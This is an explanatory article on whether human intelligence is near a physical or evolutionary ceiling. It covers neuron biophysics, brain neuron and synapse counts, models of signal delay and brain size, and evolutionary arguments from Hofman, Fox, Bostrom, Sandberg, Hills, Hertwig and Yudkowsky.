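# Physical limits on brains and whether human intelligence is near a ceiling

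## Neurons, brains and three kinds of limit

The human brain is a network of nerve cells, which take up room, need fuel and take time to send signals. Small nerve cells also misfire. Researchers disagree about how much these facts limit intelligence and whether the human brain is already close to the limit. Some neuroscientists and engineers think that human brains are about as intelligent as brains made of nerve cells can be. Others think that evolution stopped well short of that, at the point where the benefits of more brain no longer outweighed the drawbacks. There is also disagreement about whether machines, which have no nerve cells, could go far past the human level or would run into limits much like ours.

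Few people have studied the question in this general form. When asked about it for Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Vijay Balasubramanian, a University of Pennsylvania physicist who studies how neurons encode information, said he had not come across it even in science fiction. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people who were measuring something else, such as the width of a nerve fibre or the number of cells in a monkey's brain.

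### How a neuron works

A neuron, or nerve cell, has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive most of its signals, and usually one longer fibre, the axon, that carries signals to other cells. The axon divides at its far end, and its tips form synapses, the points of contact with other cells. At most synapses, a narrow gap separates the two cells. When a signal reaches the tip of the axon, the tip releases a chemical into the gap, and the chemical opens pores in the other cell's membrane.

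Those pores are ion channels, proteins that let charged atoms of sodium, potassium or calcium through the membrane. A resting neuron keeps its inside slightly negative relative to its outside, and every channel that opens shifts the voltage a little. Excitatory synapses push the voltage towards the threshold at which the cell fires, and inhibitory ones hold it back. The neuron roughly adds its inputs, because shifts that arrive close together in time accumulate on the dendrites and cell body. If the sum passes the threshold, many sodium channels at the start of the axon open, and the voltage rises sharply and falls back within about a thousandth of a second. This pulse is called a spike. It opens the channels in the next stretch of axon, which open those in the stretch after, so the spike reaches the far end at full strength. Spikes from a given neuron are much alike, so the information is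 in which neurons fire and when.

*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a review of the folded outer sheet of the forebrain, gives an estimate of around 20,000 synapses on a single excitatory neuron in the upper layers of the human temporal cortex.

Heat alone can flip an ion channel open or shut, and the voltage across the membrane changes only the odds that it will open. A neuron gets a reliable signal by having many channels, whose random errors mostly cancel. The remaining error, called channel noise, is worse in small cells and thin axons, which have room for fewer channels.

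A spike travels faster along thicker axons and along those wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation with gaps that the spike skips between. Textbook speeds range from about half a metre per second in thin bare axons to about 100 metres per second in the thickest myelinated ones, which are mostly outside the brain, in the spinal cord and the nerves of the limbs. At 10 metres per second, a plausible speed for a myelinated axon in the brain, a signal crosses 15 centimetres in 15 milliseconds. At half a metre per second it takes 300 milliseconds, longer than a person takes to press a button when a light comes on.

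Grey matter consists of cell bodies, dendrites and local connections. White matter consists mostly of long-range axons and gets its colour from myelin. According to *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014), white matter takes up about 35 per cent of the human brain, the highest share in any primate, compared with 9 per cent in the pygmy marmoset. *Making BREAD*, a review of brain-inspired computing, puts the human share nearer to half. It also reports that long connections are so sparse that two distant cortical neurons picked at random almost never have a direct link, though a path of only a few links joins them.

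### The human brain in figures

Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that the adult male brain weighs 1.5 kilograms and has 86 billion neurons. The cerebral cortex makes up 82 per cent of the weight but has only 16 billion of the neurons, while the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with very small, tightly packed cells, has 69 billion in 154 grams.

The figure of 86 billion neurons is less certain than its fame suggests, because it comes from the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked out the four individual counts, which range from 79 to 95 billion, and calculated that so small a sample only narrows the true average to between 73 and 99 billion. The one other whole-brain study he could find covered five women aged 71 to 84 and gives a range of 61 to 73 billion. Their brains were lighter on average, which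 might explain the gap, but weight and neuron number showed no clear relation among the five women. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the figure against this criticism but also recommended caution in using it. An error of a quarter matters little when comparing species whose neuron counts differ several fold, but it would make a comparison between two people useless.

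Counts for the cortex alone vary more widely. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, compares three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Within each study, some people had at least twice as many neurons as others. The figure of 16 billion is only a reasonable middle value.

The best synapse counts cover only the neocortex, which is nearly all of the cortex in humans. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* reports an average of 164 trillion in five young men, or about 10,000 per neuron if there are 16 billion neurons. The often quoted figure of 7,000 per neuron, recorded in BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, assumes 20 billion neurons and a slightly lower total. AI Impacts, a research group, found that Wikipedia had wrongly applied the 7,000 figure to every neuron in the brain, which would give a total of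 about 600 trillion synapses. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) puts the length of the myelinated fibres that connect regions through a young adult's white matter at 150,000 to 180,000 kilometres, about four times the Earth's circumference.

The brain runs on very little power. A review of the energy needs of *Synapses* reports that the brain uses 49 of the 250 millilitres of oxygen that a resting adult consumes each minute, about a fifth of the total, though it makes up only a fiftieth of the body's weight. Burning sugar with a millilitre of oxygen releases about 20 joules, so the brain draws roughly 16 watts. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives 15 watts, and many writers round up to 20. Hard thinking adds little to this. According to *The restless brain*, a task often raises the brain's energy consumption by less than 5 per cent.

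A neuron needs a moment to recover after each spike, which limits most cells to a few hundred spikes per second, and they reach such rates only in short bursts. Average rates across the whole cortex are far lower, with estimates ranging from well under one spike per second to a few. The brain's energy supply could not support much higher averages. Zimmer (2006), in *You're a Dim Bulb*, reports that the cortex consumes only enough energy to power about one per cent of its neurons at any given time.

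### Fitness optimum, neural limit, physical limit

People who say the human brain is near its limit may mean any of three limits. The fitness optimum is the brain that leaves its owner the most descendants in a given environment, taking into account all its drawbacks, including the food it burns, the years it takes to grow and the danger it adds to birth. The neural limit is the most intelligence that any brain built of neurons could have, regardless of such drawbacks. The physical limit is the most intelligence that the laws of physics allow in any material. Headroom is the gap between the present human brain and whichever limit is under discussion.

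Neurons are one material among many, so the neural limit cannot be higher than the physical limit. The brain at the fitness optimum also cannot be more intelligent than the neural limit allows. The definitions do not determine how large the gaps are.

An animal could be perfectly adapted and still be nowhere near the neural limit on intelligence, let alone the physical one. The capybara, a giant South American rodent, lives on grass and water plants. If its 75-gram brain is exactly at the fitness optimum, more neurons would require more food than they helped it find. Herculano-Houzel compares it with the capuchin monkey, whose brain weighs only 52 grams but contains 3.7 billion neurons to the capybara's 1.6 billion, and about four times as many in the cortex. The capuchin's behaviour is also much more inventive. This is a judgement from watching the animals, because no test fits both, but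 few zoologists would dispute it. Neurons can evidently support more intelligence than the capybara has, in less tissue, and the human brain shows that they can support far more than the capuchin has.

Some simple algebra makes the point general. Let I(n) be the intelligence of a brain with n neurons, b the number of extra descendants that each unit of intelligence brings, and c the number that each neuron costs. Apart from a constant, fitness is then bI(n) − cn. If each added neuron helps less than the one before, fitness peaks where the slope of I(n) equals c/b. That slope is above zero, so at the fitness optimum more neurons would still make the animal more intelligent. Intelligence stops rising only at a larger n, where the slope reaches zero. (The neural limit may be higher still, because it allows neurons of any kind in any arrangement, and the formula varies only their number.)

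The distance between the two points depends on how intelligence rises with the number of neurons. If it climbs steeply and then flattens abruptly, an animal at its fitness optimum is also close to the most intelligence that extra neurons could give it. If it levels off gradually, the animal may be far below that maximum. Much of the disagreement about how much more intelligent humans could be is about which curve is correct, and nobody has measured it.

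### What "near optimal" can mean

Researchers use "near optimal" and "near the limit" for all three kinds of limit, often without saying which they mean. Hofman, for example, argues that with the human brain evolution has "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", yet he also calculates that processing capacity would keep growing up to a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present one. Both statements can be true only if the extra volume would add little. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that he doubts there is a hard limit on brain function and expects diminishing returns instead. A brain could be "near the limit" in that sense, with each addition bringing less than the last, even if there is no fixed maximum.

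The same words also describe efficiency, meaning work done per joule of energy, and here the confusion is more harmful. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay comparing brains with computer chips, concludes that the energy used by the brain's wiring is within about a factor of ten of the minimum needed to send signals through a network with the brain's layout. Even if that is right, it concerns the energy per signal and leaves open how many signals could be sent with more energy. A machine that did a hundred times less work per joule than a brain, but drew 150 kilowatts where the brain draws 15 watts, would still do a hundred times more work in total. Whether it would be more intelligent would depend on what the work was.

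There is also no agreed unit for the brain's work. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* estimates that the brain's synapses perform the rough equivalent of at least 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per second, but warns against taking the analogy with computers literally. A report from Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, estimates how much computing a machine would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain. It judges that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. Estimates of the brain's efficiency therefore differ by a factor of a hundred depending on whether they count synaptic activity or the computing needed to match the brain's performance.

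### Measuring intelligence

Psychologists measure intelligence with IQ tests, which are sets of problems on vocabulary, number, pattern and memory. The score compares a person with others of the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and scale the results so that about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. People who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on the rest. The general factor, or g, is a statistical summary of that tendency, and it accounts for a large part of the differences between people's scores. Neither g nor IQ measures how much ability a person has in absolute terms. The IQ scale has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 150 ranks very high among humans but is not one and a half times as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 100.

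Researchers test animals with puzzles, such as a box that opens only if the animal pulls the right lever. They also search field reports for innovations, meaning new foods or new ways of getting familiar ones. In a common test of self-control, the experimenter puts food inside a clear tube, and the animal has to go round to the open end instead of grabbing at the food through the wall. All of these measures depend on eyesight, appetite and the use of hands or beak as well as on intelligence. Some biologists have turned to anatomy instead, mainly to the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain mass with the mass expected for its body size. Capuchins rank far above gorillas by that measure, but gorillas do better in tests of cognition.

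Engineers test machines on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually scored by the share completed correctly. Once the best systems get nearly everything right, a benchmark can't measure further progress, even if the systems keep improving. A high score also predicts less about a machine's performance on other tasks than it does about a person's. The general factor is a finding about how humans differ from one another, and a machine can do very well on one set of tasks and fail at another that any human with the same score would find easy.

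No single scale measures intelligence in animals, humans and machines. A capybara cannot sit an IQ test, and a program that only answers written questions cannot take an animal test that involves reaching around a tube. Even when a machine can take a test written for people, its score only ranks it against humans, and the top of that ranking is just the best human performance so far. Because there is no unit for how much further intelligence could rise, any estimate has to measure something else, usually the number of neurons, signal speed or operations per second, and then argue that intelligence rises with it.

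## The view that neuron-based brains are near their physical limit

Like any growing network, a larger brain needs more connections. These take up room and lengthen the existing connections, so signals take longer to cross the brain. If this delay eventually outweighs what the new neurons contribute, a brain beyond a certain size gains nothing by growing. Few neuroscientists would dispute that. People who think humans are close to the neural limit also believe that this size is near that of our own brains.

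### How long a signal takes to reach every memory

Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick give the most explicit calculation in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* (1995). They conclude that heat is not the obstacle, because blood carries it away and a larger brain can have more blood vessels. In their model, the vessels' share of the brain's volume doubles whenever the brain's width doubles. Blood now fills about a fourteenth of the brain, so the brain could become eight times as wide before vessels took up about half of it. They propose that response time sets a limit at a much smaller size.

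They define an intelligent system as one that compares its present situation with memories of past ones. Its intelligence depends on how much memory it can search per unit of time and how fast information arrives from the senses. They deliberately leave out how cleverly it searches. For simplicity, they count every synapse as one memory and assume that an incoming signal must be able to reach them all. The signal takes time to cross the synapses along the way and to travel through the axons between them.

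Suppose there are M synapses and each connects to I others. One step reaches I synapses, two steps reach I², and P steps reach Iᴾ, so reaching all M takes log M / log I steps. With 10,000 connections each, three steps reach a trillion synapses and four reach ten thousand trillion, more than the thousand trillion (10¹⁵) in the paper's example. Increasing the number of connections per synapse reduces the number of steps but requires more axons. The brain's volume grows with the number of axons, so its width grows with the cube root of I.

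Cochrane and colleagues allow 2 milliseconds for each synapse and a speed of 10 metres per second in the axons. They take a brain with 10,000 connections per synapse to be 10 centimetres wide. Put together, these values give a response time, in milliseconds, of

T = 2 × 15 / log₁₀(I) + 10 × (I / 10,000)^(1/3)

where the part before the plus sign is time at synapses and the part after it is time in axons.

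| Connections per synapse | Steps | Time at synapses (ms) | Time in axons (ms) | Total (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 2.2 | 17.2 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 14.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 6.0 | 21.5 | 27.5 |

At 10 metres per second, a signal travels one centimetre per millisecond, so the delay in axons in milliseconds equals the width of the brain in centimetres. More connections per neuron reduce the delay at synapses but increase the delay in axons, and the total hardly changes between 100 and 10,000 connections. The human brain is at the upper end of that range and is about three milliseconds slower than the fastest brain in the table.

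The paper also considers two extremes. If each synapse has only two connections, a signal takes about 50 steps and a tenth of a second. If every synapse connects to every other, a signal takes one step but has to cross an enormous brain. Cochrane and colleagues give widths of 1.25 centimetres and 100 metres for these brains, but their own rule gives about 0.6 centimetres and 460 metres. Both designs are unworkable with either set of widths, so the error doesn't affect the argument.

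They conclude that human neurons have about 10,000 connections because that number suits the speed of the parts, not because thinking itself requires it. When they also vary the speed of the axons, they find a broad plateau in performance. The human brain performs 20 to 30 per cent below the best brain on this plateau, which has about twice the human volume. They close by estimating that we are within 10 to 20 per cent of the absolute maximum. They argue that genetic engineering could not bring a tenfold gain because it would have to improve the axons, the synapses, the length of the electrical pulse and the energy supply all at once.

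The plateau is the strongest part of the argument. The model's input values are rough, and any correction to them would shift a sharp peak but barely move a plateau. The paper elsewhere gives the brain 10¹⁴ synapses instead of 10¹⁵, and using that number changes each total in the table by at most a millisecond. If a brain made of these parts has to search a fixed number of synapses, rewiring it cannot make it much faster.

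But the table keeps the number of synapses fixed, although a larger brain would have more. A brain with twice as many synapses, each still with 10,000 connections, would be 12.6 centimetres wide, and its response time would rise from 17.5 to about 20.3 milliseconds. It would search twice as much memory in 16 per cent more time, which makes it about 70 per cent more intelligent by the paper's definition. A brain with ten times as many synapses would be almost six times as intelligent, and the formula includes no size beyond which intelligence stops increasing.

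The limit on size comes from a separate assumption, that a brain works best when a signal can cross it within the duration of one pulse. Cochrane and colleagues put the pulse at roughly 10 milliseconds, which at 10 metres per second gives a brain 10 centimetres wide. A pulse actually lasts about one millisecond, which by the same rule would make the ideal brain one centimetre wide. It is also unclear why a thought must finish within one pulse. Cochrane and colleagues themselves estimate that a person needs about a tenth of a second to see a threat, recognise it, decide what to do and send the command to the muscles. That is several times longer than any total in the table, so a few more milliseconds of travel would matter little to most decisions.

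Their estimate for faster axons has a different weakness. It assumes that the brain is nearly all wiring, with white matter making up about 90 per cent of it. They reckon that doubling an axon's speed takes four times the volume. If the whole brain quadrupled in volume, it would be about 1.6 times as wide, and the longer distances would cut the gain in speed from 100 per cent to about 25. Extra blood vessels would reduce it further, to 15. With Hofman's figure of 35 per cent for white matter, quadrupling the white matter only doubles the brain's volume and makes it 1.27 times as wide. The gain before blood vessels is then close to 60 per cent.

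### What the cortex leaves for the rest of the brain

Hofman derived his limit from anatomy. He plotted the volumes of grey and white matter in the cortex against whole-brain volume across monkeys, apes and humans. Grey matter rises with brain volume to the power 0.985 and white matter to the power 1.241. When brain volume doubles, grey matter roughly doubles, while white matter grows about 2.4-fold. The number of connections grows faster than the number of units they connect, so the human cerebrum has about three times as many cortical processing units as a rhesus monkey's but six times as many myelinated axons.

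Hofman extended his curves past the size of the human brain and subtracted the volume of the cortex from the total, which left the volume of the rest of the brain, including the cerebellum and the brainstem. This remainder grows at first, reaches a maximum of 366 cubic centimetres in a brain of 3,575 cubic centimetres, and then shrinks to nothing in a brain of about 8,750 cubic centimetres. An animal without a brainstem could not breathe, so that size is an absolute upper limit for a brain built like a primate's, and Hofman does not expect evolution to come anywhere near it.

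He treats the earlier point, at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, as the size at which processing capacity peaks. Beyond it, he argues, the cortex gains neurons at the expense of the structures it works with, and the brain becomes worse at combining their activity. Shrinkage in those structures is a plausible warning sign, since the cerebellum alone has most of the brain's neurons. But his curve shows volume, and he doesn't show that any measure of processing capacity peaks at the same size. By the same curves, a brain of 4,500 cubic centimetres would have about 15 cubic centimetres less tissue outside the cortex than a brain of 3,575, but over 900 more inside it. Nothing in the anatomy explains why that change would make an animal less intelligent.

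An older argument about folding gives a similar size. The cortex folds to fit into the skull, and the fibres that join each fold, or gyrus, to the rest of the brain have to pass through an opening at the fold's base. In 1984 Prothero and Sundsten, whose work Hofman describes, called this opening the gyral window. Larger brains have more folds, but narrower ones. In their model, the total area of the windows increases until the brain reaches 2,800 cubic centimetres, about twice the human volume, and then decreases. A brain larger than that would have more cortex but less room for fibres to leave it, so its parts would work together less well and it would respond more slowly.

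Both arguments extend a trend far beyond the animals it was based on. Humans have the largest brains of any living primate, at about 1,400 cubic centimetres, and the chimpanzee's is less than a third of that, so Hofman's curves depend on a single species at the upper end of the data. The curves peak at two and a half times the human volume and end at more than six times it.

The position of the peak is also very sensitive to the starting values, because the part of the brain outside the cortex is a small difference between large numbers. Hofman puts the whole cortex at about 80 per cent of the human brain, so if white matter is 35 per cent, grey matter is 45 per cent. With those shares, his exponents give a peak at about 4,100 cubic centimetres. He also gives a figure of 50 per cent for human grey matter, which lowers the peak to about 2,800.

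Hofman's forecast conflicts with another regularity he reports, that the cerebellum makes up 10 to 15 per cent of brain mass in different orders of mammals. At the brain size where his forecast peaks, everything outside the cortex has only about 10 per cent of the volume, which the cerebellum alone would normally fill. One of the two trends must therefore break down before a primate brain becomes that large. Elephants have brains of about 5 kilograms, well past the size at which he expects primates to decline, but 97 per cent of their neurons are in the cerebellum, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. This shows that the proportions of a primate brain do not apply to all brains, though it does not make elephants more intelligent than people. Hofman accepts that his forecast assumes a constant design and that evolution could produce new structures or more specialised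 areas.

These figures are hard to reconcile with his claim that humans are nearly at the limit, which goes back to Hofman's *Brain evolution in hominids* (2001). He puts modern humans at about two thirds of the maximum in his model, which would leave room for a 50% increase. The gap in brain size is larger, since growing from 1,400 to 3,500 cubic centimetres would multiply it by 2.5. By his account, brains in the human line tripled from roughly chimpanzee size in about 2.5 million years, so this further growth would be nearly as large in proportion.

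Hofman relies on other people's work for evidence that so much extra tissue would add little. He cites the plateau that Cochrane and colleagues found and shares their idea that a brain's task is to compare incoming signals with as many memories as possible in the least time. The two estimates therefore don't independently confirm each other. His anatomical work does give good reason to think that a primate brain several times larger than ours would need a different layout.

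### What each improvement would cost

Science journalist Douglas Fox gathered the biological arguments for this view in a 2011 Scientific American article. He considered four changes that might make a brain more intelligent and found that each had a drawback.

Adding neurons makes the brain larger and increases its energy use. In most mammals the neurons themselves also get bigger as the brain grows, so they sit further apart and need longer axons. Adding connections also takes space and energy, and communication already accounts for 80 per cent of the energy the human cortex consumes. Jan Karbowski, a computational neuroscientist, gave Fox the example of the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain. In a larger brain it would need more axons to keep the halves equally well connected, and thicker ones to prevent extra delay. The enlarged bundle would then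 push the halves so far apart that the benefit would disappear.

Brains limit their wiring by grouping neurons with similar functions into tightly connected modules and running few long axons between modules. Larger brains have more of these specialised areas, which neuroscientists long regarded as a mark of intelligence. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, told Scientific American that the areas compensate for the shortage of connections and are not evidence that a brain is smarter.

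Faster axons also use more energy. According to Balasubramanian, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster. The remaining option is to pack smaller neurons more closely together, but Laughlin's calculations suggest that channel noise would make axons useless if they were much thinner than the thinnest in the cortex.

The need for more food bears on the fitness optimum, whereas noise and conduction delay would restrict a brain however well its owner ate. In the Scientific American interview *How Physics Limits Intelligence* (2011), Fox imagined a person who needed 4,000 calories a day instead of 2,000 and spent 30 per cent of them on the brain instead of 20. He pointed out that the brain's share would not go to the muscles people need for chasing big game. That brain would have three times the energy supply of ours, and nothing in physics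 forbids it. The person would only need to eat more, which is a serious problem for a hunter but a minor one for someone who can easily buy food.

Fox also considers the changes one at a time, but evolution can combine several and sometimes avoid a drawback. In primates, for example, neurons stay small and densely packed as the brain grows. An estimate of the limits of mammal brains based only on rodents would have left out this possibility and been too low. An estimate based only on primates could be too low for a similar reason.

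Two further arguments in the article conflict. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth pointed out that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains but use the same basic circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events. When separate lines of evolution arrive at the same arrangement, it may be because little remains to improve. Heinrich Reichert, a developmental neurobiologist, told Scientific American that evolution cannot start from scratch and has to build with parts that are half a billion years old. If he is right, animals may share a design because they inherited the same parts and could not replace them. A better arrangement of neurons might then exist that evolution cannot reach by small steps. Reichert's point is a good reason to expect little further evolution, but it weakens the case that the shared design is the best possible one.

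The article also describes two studies of differences between people. Martijn van den Heuvel and his colleagues used brain scans to measure how many intermediate areas a signal passes through between regions, and found that people with shorter paths had higher IQs. Edward Bullmore's group tested 29 healthy people and found the best working memory in those whose brain areas communicated most directly and quickly. Bullmore concluded, as Scientific American quotes him, that "you can't simply minimize wiring". Both studies show only correlations, and the second had a small sample. But if the correlations reflect cause and effect, they support both sides. They suggest that the benefits of long connections outweigh their drawbacks, as Fox argued, but also that the average brain has fewer or slower long connections than neurons allow, since some people have more or faster ones.

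Even Laughlin, Fox's main source on physical limits, did not think that they add up to a ceiling. When he said that the axons of the cortex are "pretty close to the physical limit", he was talking about their width. A minimum width limits how many axons fit into a cubic centimetre, but not how large a brain can be. Like Balasubramanian, he expected diminishing returns for the brain as a whole, and Scientific American printed his view again when Fox revised the article for a special edition in 2015.

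Fox was equally cautious in the interview. He thought neuron-based life could have a maximum intelligence, perhaps not far above ours, but said it did not follow that humans had reached it. He compared pursuing more intelligence to holding a hand over a barbecue, which has no fixed time limit but hurts more the longer it goes on. The magazine's diagram of the four changes had a less cautious heading, "Why We Probably Cannot Get Much Smarter".

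## The view that evolution stopped at the best trade-off, not at the limit

Natural selection favours intelligence only so far as it helps animals leave more descendants. The size of the human brain therefore shows how much brain was worth having for people who hunted and gathered their food. People who hold this view accept the costs that Fox described. They think those costs explain why our ancestors' brains stopped growing, but do not show that a more intelligent brain made of neurons is impossible.

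*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a paper on how quickly an AI could improve itself, explains the trade-off in terms of energy. An animal can use a unit of energy for its brain, its immune system or something else. If the energy would do more for survival and reproduction in the immune system, selection favours animals with smaller brains and stronger immune systems, until an extra unit would help equally in either.

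The balance depends on how much more intelligent extra tissue makes the animal and on how many more descendants that intelligence brings. Extra tissue can keep adding intelligence after the added intelligence has stopped bringing more descendants. A hunter who already outwits every deer catches no more of them by becoming cleverer. Yudkowsky's other example is the mathematician John von Neumann, by reputation one of the most intelligent people in history, who had one child. In the formula for fitness given earlier, bI(n) − cn, a small benefit in descendants means a small b. The smaller b is, the more steeply intelligence is still rising at the number of neurons where fitness peaks.

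The best trade-off can also change. Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from how their brains work rather than how big they are. A better-organised brain could have done the same thinking with less tissue, and selection might then have shrunk it. In the human line the brain grew several fold instead, so the improvements must have made extra tissue more worthwhile. The best brain size changed without any change in the physics of neurons, so a halt in growth does not by itself show that brains have reached a physical limit.

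### Why evolution has not already done it

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned this reasoning into a test for proposals to improve human abilities. They call it the evolutionary optimality challenge. If a drug, gene or implant would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved to be that way? Anyone who cannot answer should suspect a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer.

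The trade-offs have changed since human brains evolved. Hunter-gatherers had to notice movement at the edge of their attention, because it might be a predator or an enemy, and they had little use for shutting out everything except one task. A student preparing for an exam needs to do just that, so Bostrom and Sandberg consider better concentration a promising target for enhancement. They apply the same reasoning to larger brains, since plentiful food makes the extra energy easier to supply and caesarean sections make it safer to deliver babies with larger heads.

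People may also value things that do not increase their number of descendants. Greater mathematical ability could make someone's life better, through a good job or the pleasure of mathematics, even if it left them with fewer children. Bostrom and Sandberg add that anyone who gives this answer in support of a change must explain how the change would reduce fitness and judge that loss worth bearing. If no plausible loss comes to mind, the change probably has an effect that nobody has understood, which could be a serious medical one.

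Finally, evolution may have been unable to make the change. Cells cannot make high-performance silicon chips, so no animal has evolved chips to assist its neurons, even if they would have been useful. A change can also be out of reach because every small step towards it does harm. The human appendix may be an example. Losing it would probably have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix gets infected more easily, so selection could not shrink it away gradually. Biologists call a design a local optimum when any small change makes it worse, although a large one might improve it.

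The chip example concerns only the physical limit, because a brain with chips in it is no longer made only of neurons. Local optima matter for the neural limit too, if Reichert is right that evolution has to build with ancient parts.

None of this proves that humans have much headroom. Someone who believes that the brain is at its neural limit can simply answer the challenge by saying that neurons cannot do any better. But there are now other possible explanations, and some of them would have stopped the brain from growing whether or not it was near a limit. The test also doesn't justify optimism about brain-enhancing drugs. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) repeats the warning that attempts to enhance poorly understood evolved systems often fail or backfire.

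### Trade-offs between abilities

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked much the same question in 2011 about drugs that people take to sharpen their thinking. They rejected the assumption that more of any mental ability is always better. Their argument is narrower than the Association for Psychological Science's press release *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* suggests, since it presents their paper as a warning that there are limits on how smart humans can get.

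Attention involves such a trade-off. A person gains less per second the longer they work on a task, but switching to another task also takes time. If F(t) is the gain from t seconds on one task and T is the time needed to switch, the average gain per second is F(t) / (t + T). The best time to switch is when the current task's gain per second has fallen to that average. Hills and Hertwig illustrate this with a switching time of 5 seconds and F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t), which rises quickly and then levels off. Someone who switches after one second gains an average of 0.075 per second. The average peaks at 0.104 after about three seconds and falls to 0.067 after ten, forming an inverted U. A drug that lengthened attention from three seconds to ten would therefore reduce the average gain by more than a third.

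Some drug studies fit this pattern. In one, modafinil, which keeps people awake, improved performance only among participants with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped people who did badly on a word-association test but made good performers worse.

The inverted U applies to the length of attention when everything else stays the same. If the person in the example learned twice as fast, so that F(t) = 1 − e^(−1.2t), the curve would still rise and fall, but its peak would be about 25 per cent higher. Halving the switching time instead would raise the peak by almost 50 per cent. The model gives the best length of attention for a particular brain, but it doesn't include a limit on how good the brain can be.

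Hills and Hertwig also argue that improving one ability can damage another. If both abilities have diminishing returns and evolution has already found the best balance, improving one further gains less than the other loses. One of their examples is Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to the psychologist Alexander Luria to have no distinct limits. He was bad at remembering faces because he saw each change of expression as something new. One man is weak evidence about everyone else, but they also report that people with a large working memory often fail to notice their own name in a nearby conversation.

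*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay on whether the brain's trade-offs also apply to AI, raises an objection to a strict version of this idea. Among most people, mental abilities are positively correlated, a pattern that the general factor, g, summarises. This is compatible with trade-offs, just as people with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars although nobody can spend the same money twice. But it suggests that some people have more resources to divide among their abilities, and so that the average brain falls short of what human neurons can do.

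Hills and Hertwig deny that trade-offs make the human mind optimal or impossible to improve, but they think evolutionary theory makes an all-round "supermind" extremely unlikely. That forecast is sensible for drugs, which adjust a brain that evolution has already balanced, but much less secure for a brain with more neurons or a different layout. The Association for Psychological Science compares intelligence to height, noting that most human hearts could not pump blood to the head of a person eight feet tall. A giraffe's heart pumps blood to a head about twice that high. The way the rest of the human body is built limits human height, and trade-offs in human thinking may be limits of the same kind.

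### Whether a shared design is a finished one

A local optimum could also be the best possible design. The best argument for this is Roth's point about the circuits that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals share, since lineages that started from different places would be unlikely to end up with the same poor design. But if they inherited the same parts, as Reichert's point suggests, they did not start from very different places.

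Separate lines of evolution can also miss the same improvement. Yudkowsky points out that evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate stages are so hard to reach. The few examples are mostly molecular machines inside cells. Insects and vertebrates evolved legs separately, but this doesn't show that legs are the best way to travel on a road.

Even if the brain's circuits are as good as they can be, it is unclear what that implies about intelligence. According to Scientific American, a honeybee with a brain of about a milligram navigates mazes and landscapes as well as mammals do, which is strong evidence that its design for navigation is mature. A human brain weighs about 1.5 million times as much, yet on Roth's account its navigation circuits have the same basic arrangement, so animals that share a design can differ as much in intelligence as a bee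 and a person. Roth also told the magazine that intelligence correlates closely only with the number of neurons in the cortex and the speed of their activity. Both can vary a great deal while the circuits stay the same, so his argument supports a limit on the basic circuit much more than a limit on intelligence.

### Why humans may be near the minimum for civilisation

Another argument for headroom comes from timing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, and that we started one because we were the first to become capable of it.

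The argument depends on culture changing much faster than evolution. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes about 230,000 years to spread from one in ten thousand members of a population to half. People went from the first farms to the Moon in about 10,000 years. A species whose intelligence was slowly rising would therefore build a civilisation soon after it became able to, before evolution had raised its intelligence far above the minimum needed.

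Yudkowsky adds that the evolution of human ancestors shows no sign of approaching a maximum. He reads the fossil record as showing brain size growing at a steady or slightly increasing rate. A mutation with a small advantage s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, so if each improvement had helped much less than the one before, most would have been lost and progress would have stalled. He accepts that selection for intelligence probably became stronger, which could hide some diminishing returns. He also acknowledges that brain size is a loose guide to intelligence. The fossil record is too thin to rule out a levelling off near the end.

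He also considers the possibility that humans did so much better than chimpanzees mainly because language let them accumulate knowledge. A species can acquire that ability only once, so a further increase in intelligence might bring much smaller gains. Yudkowsky replies that "such a young species as ours" is unlikely to be 99 per cent of the way past such a threshold already, but he offers no measurement to support this judgement.

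The dates are a more serious problem for the timing argument, which works best if brains were still improving when civilisation began. Brains had reached roughly their present size well over 100,000 years before the first farms. Yudkowsky notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and infers that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in recent evolutionary history. Farming began separately in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. A change in climate explains that much better than a simultaneous improvement in everyone's brains.

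One reply is that brains kept improving without getting bigger. Bostrom and Sandberg cite evidence of selection within the last 37,000 years on genes involved in brain development, but those genes don't necessarily affect intelligence. A better reply is that the delay suggests limited ability. A species far above the minimum might not have needed 100,000 years to start planting crops, unless the climate made farming impossible.

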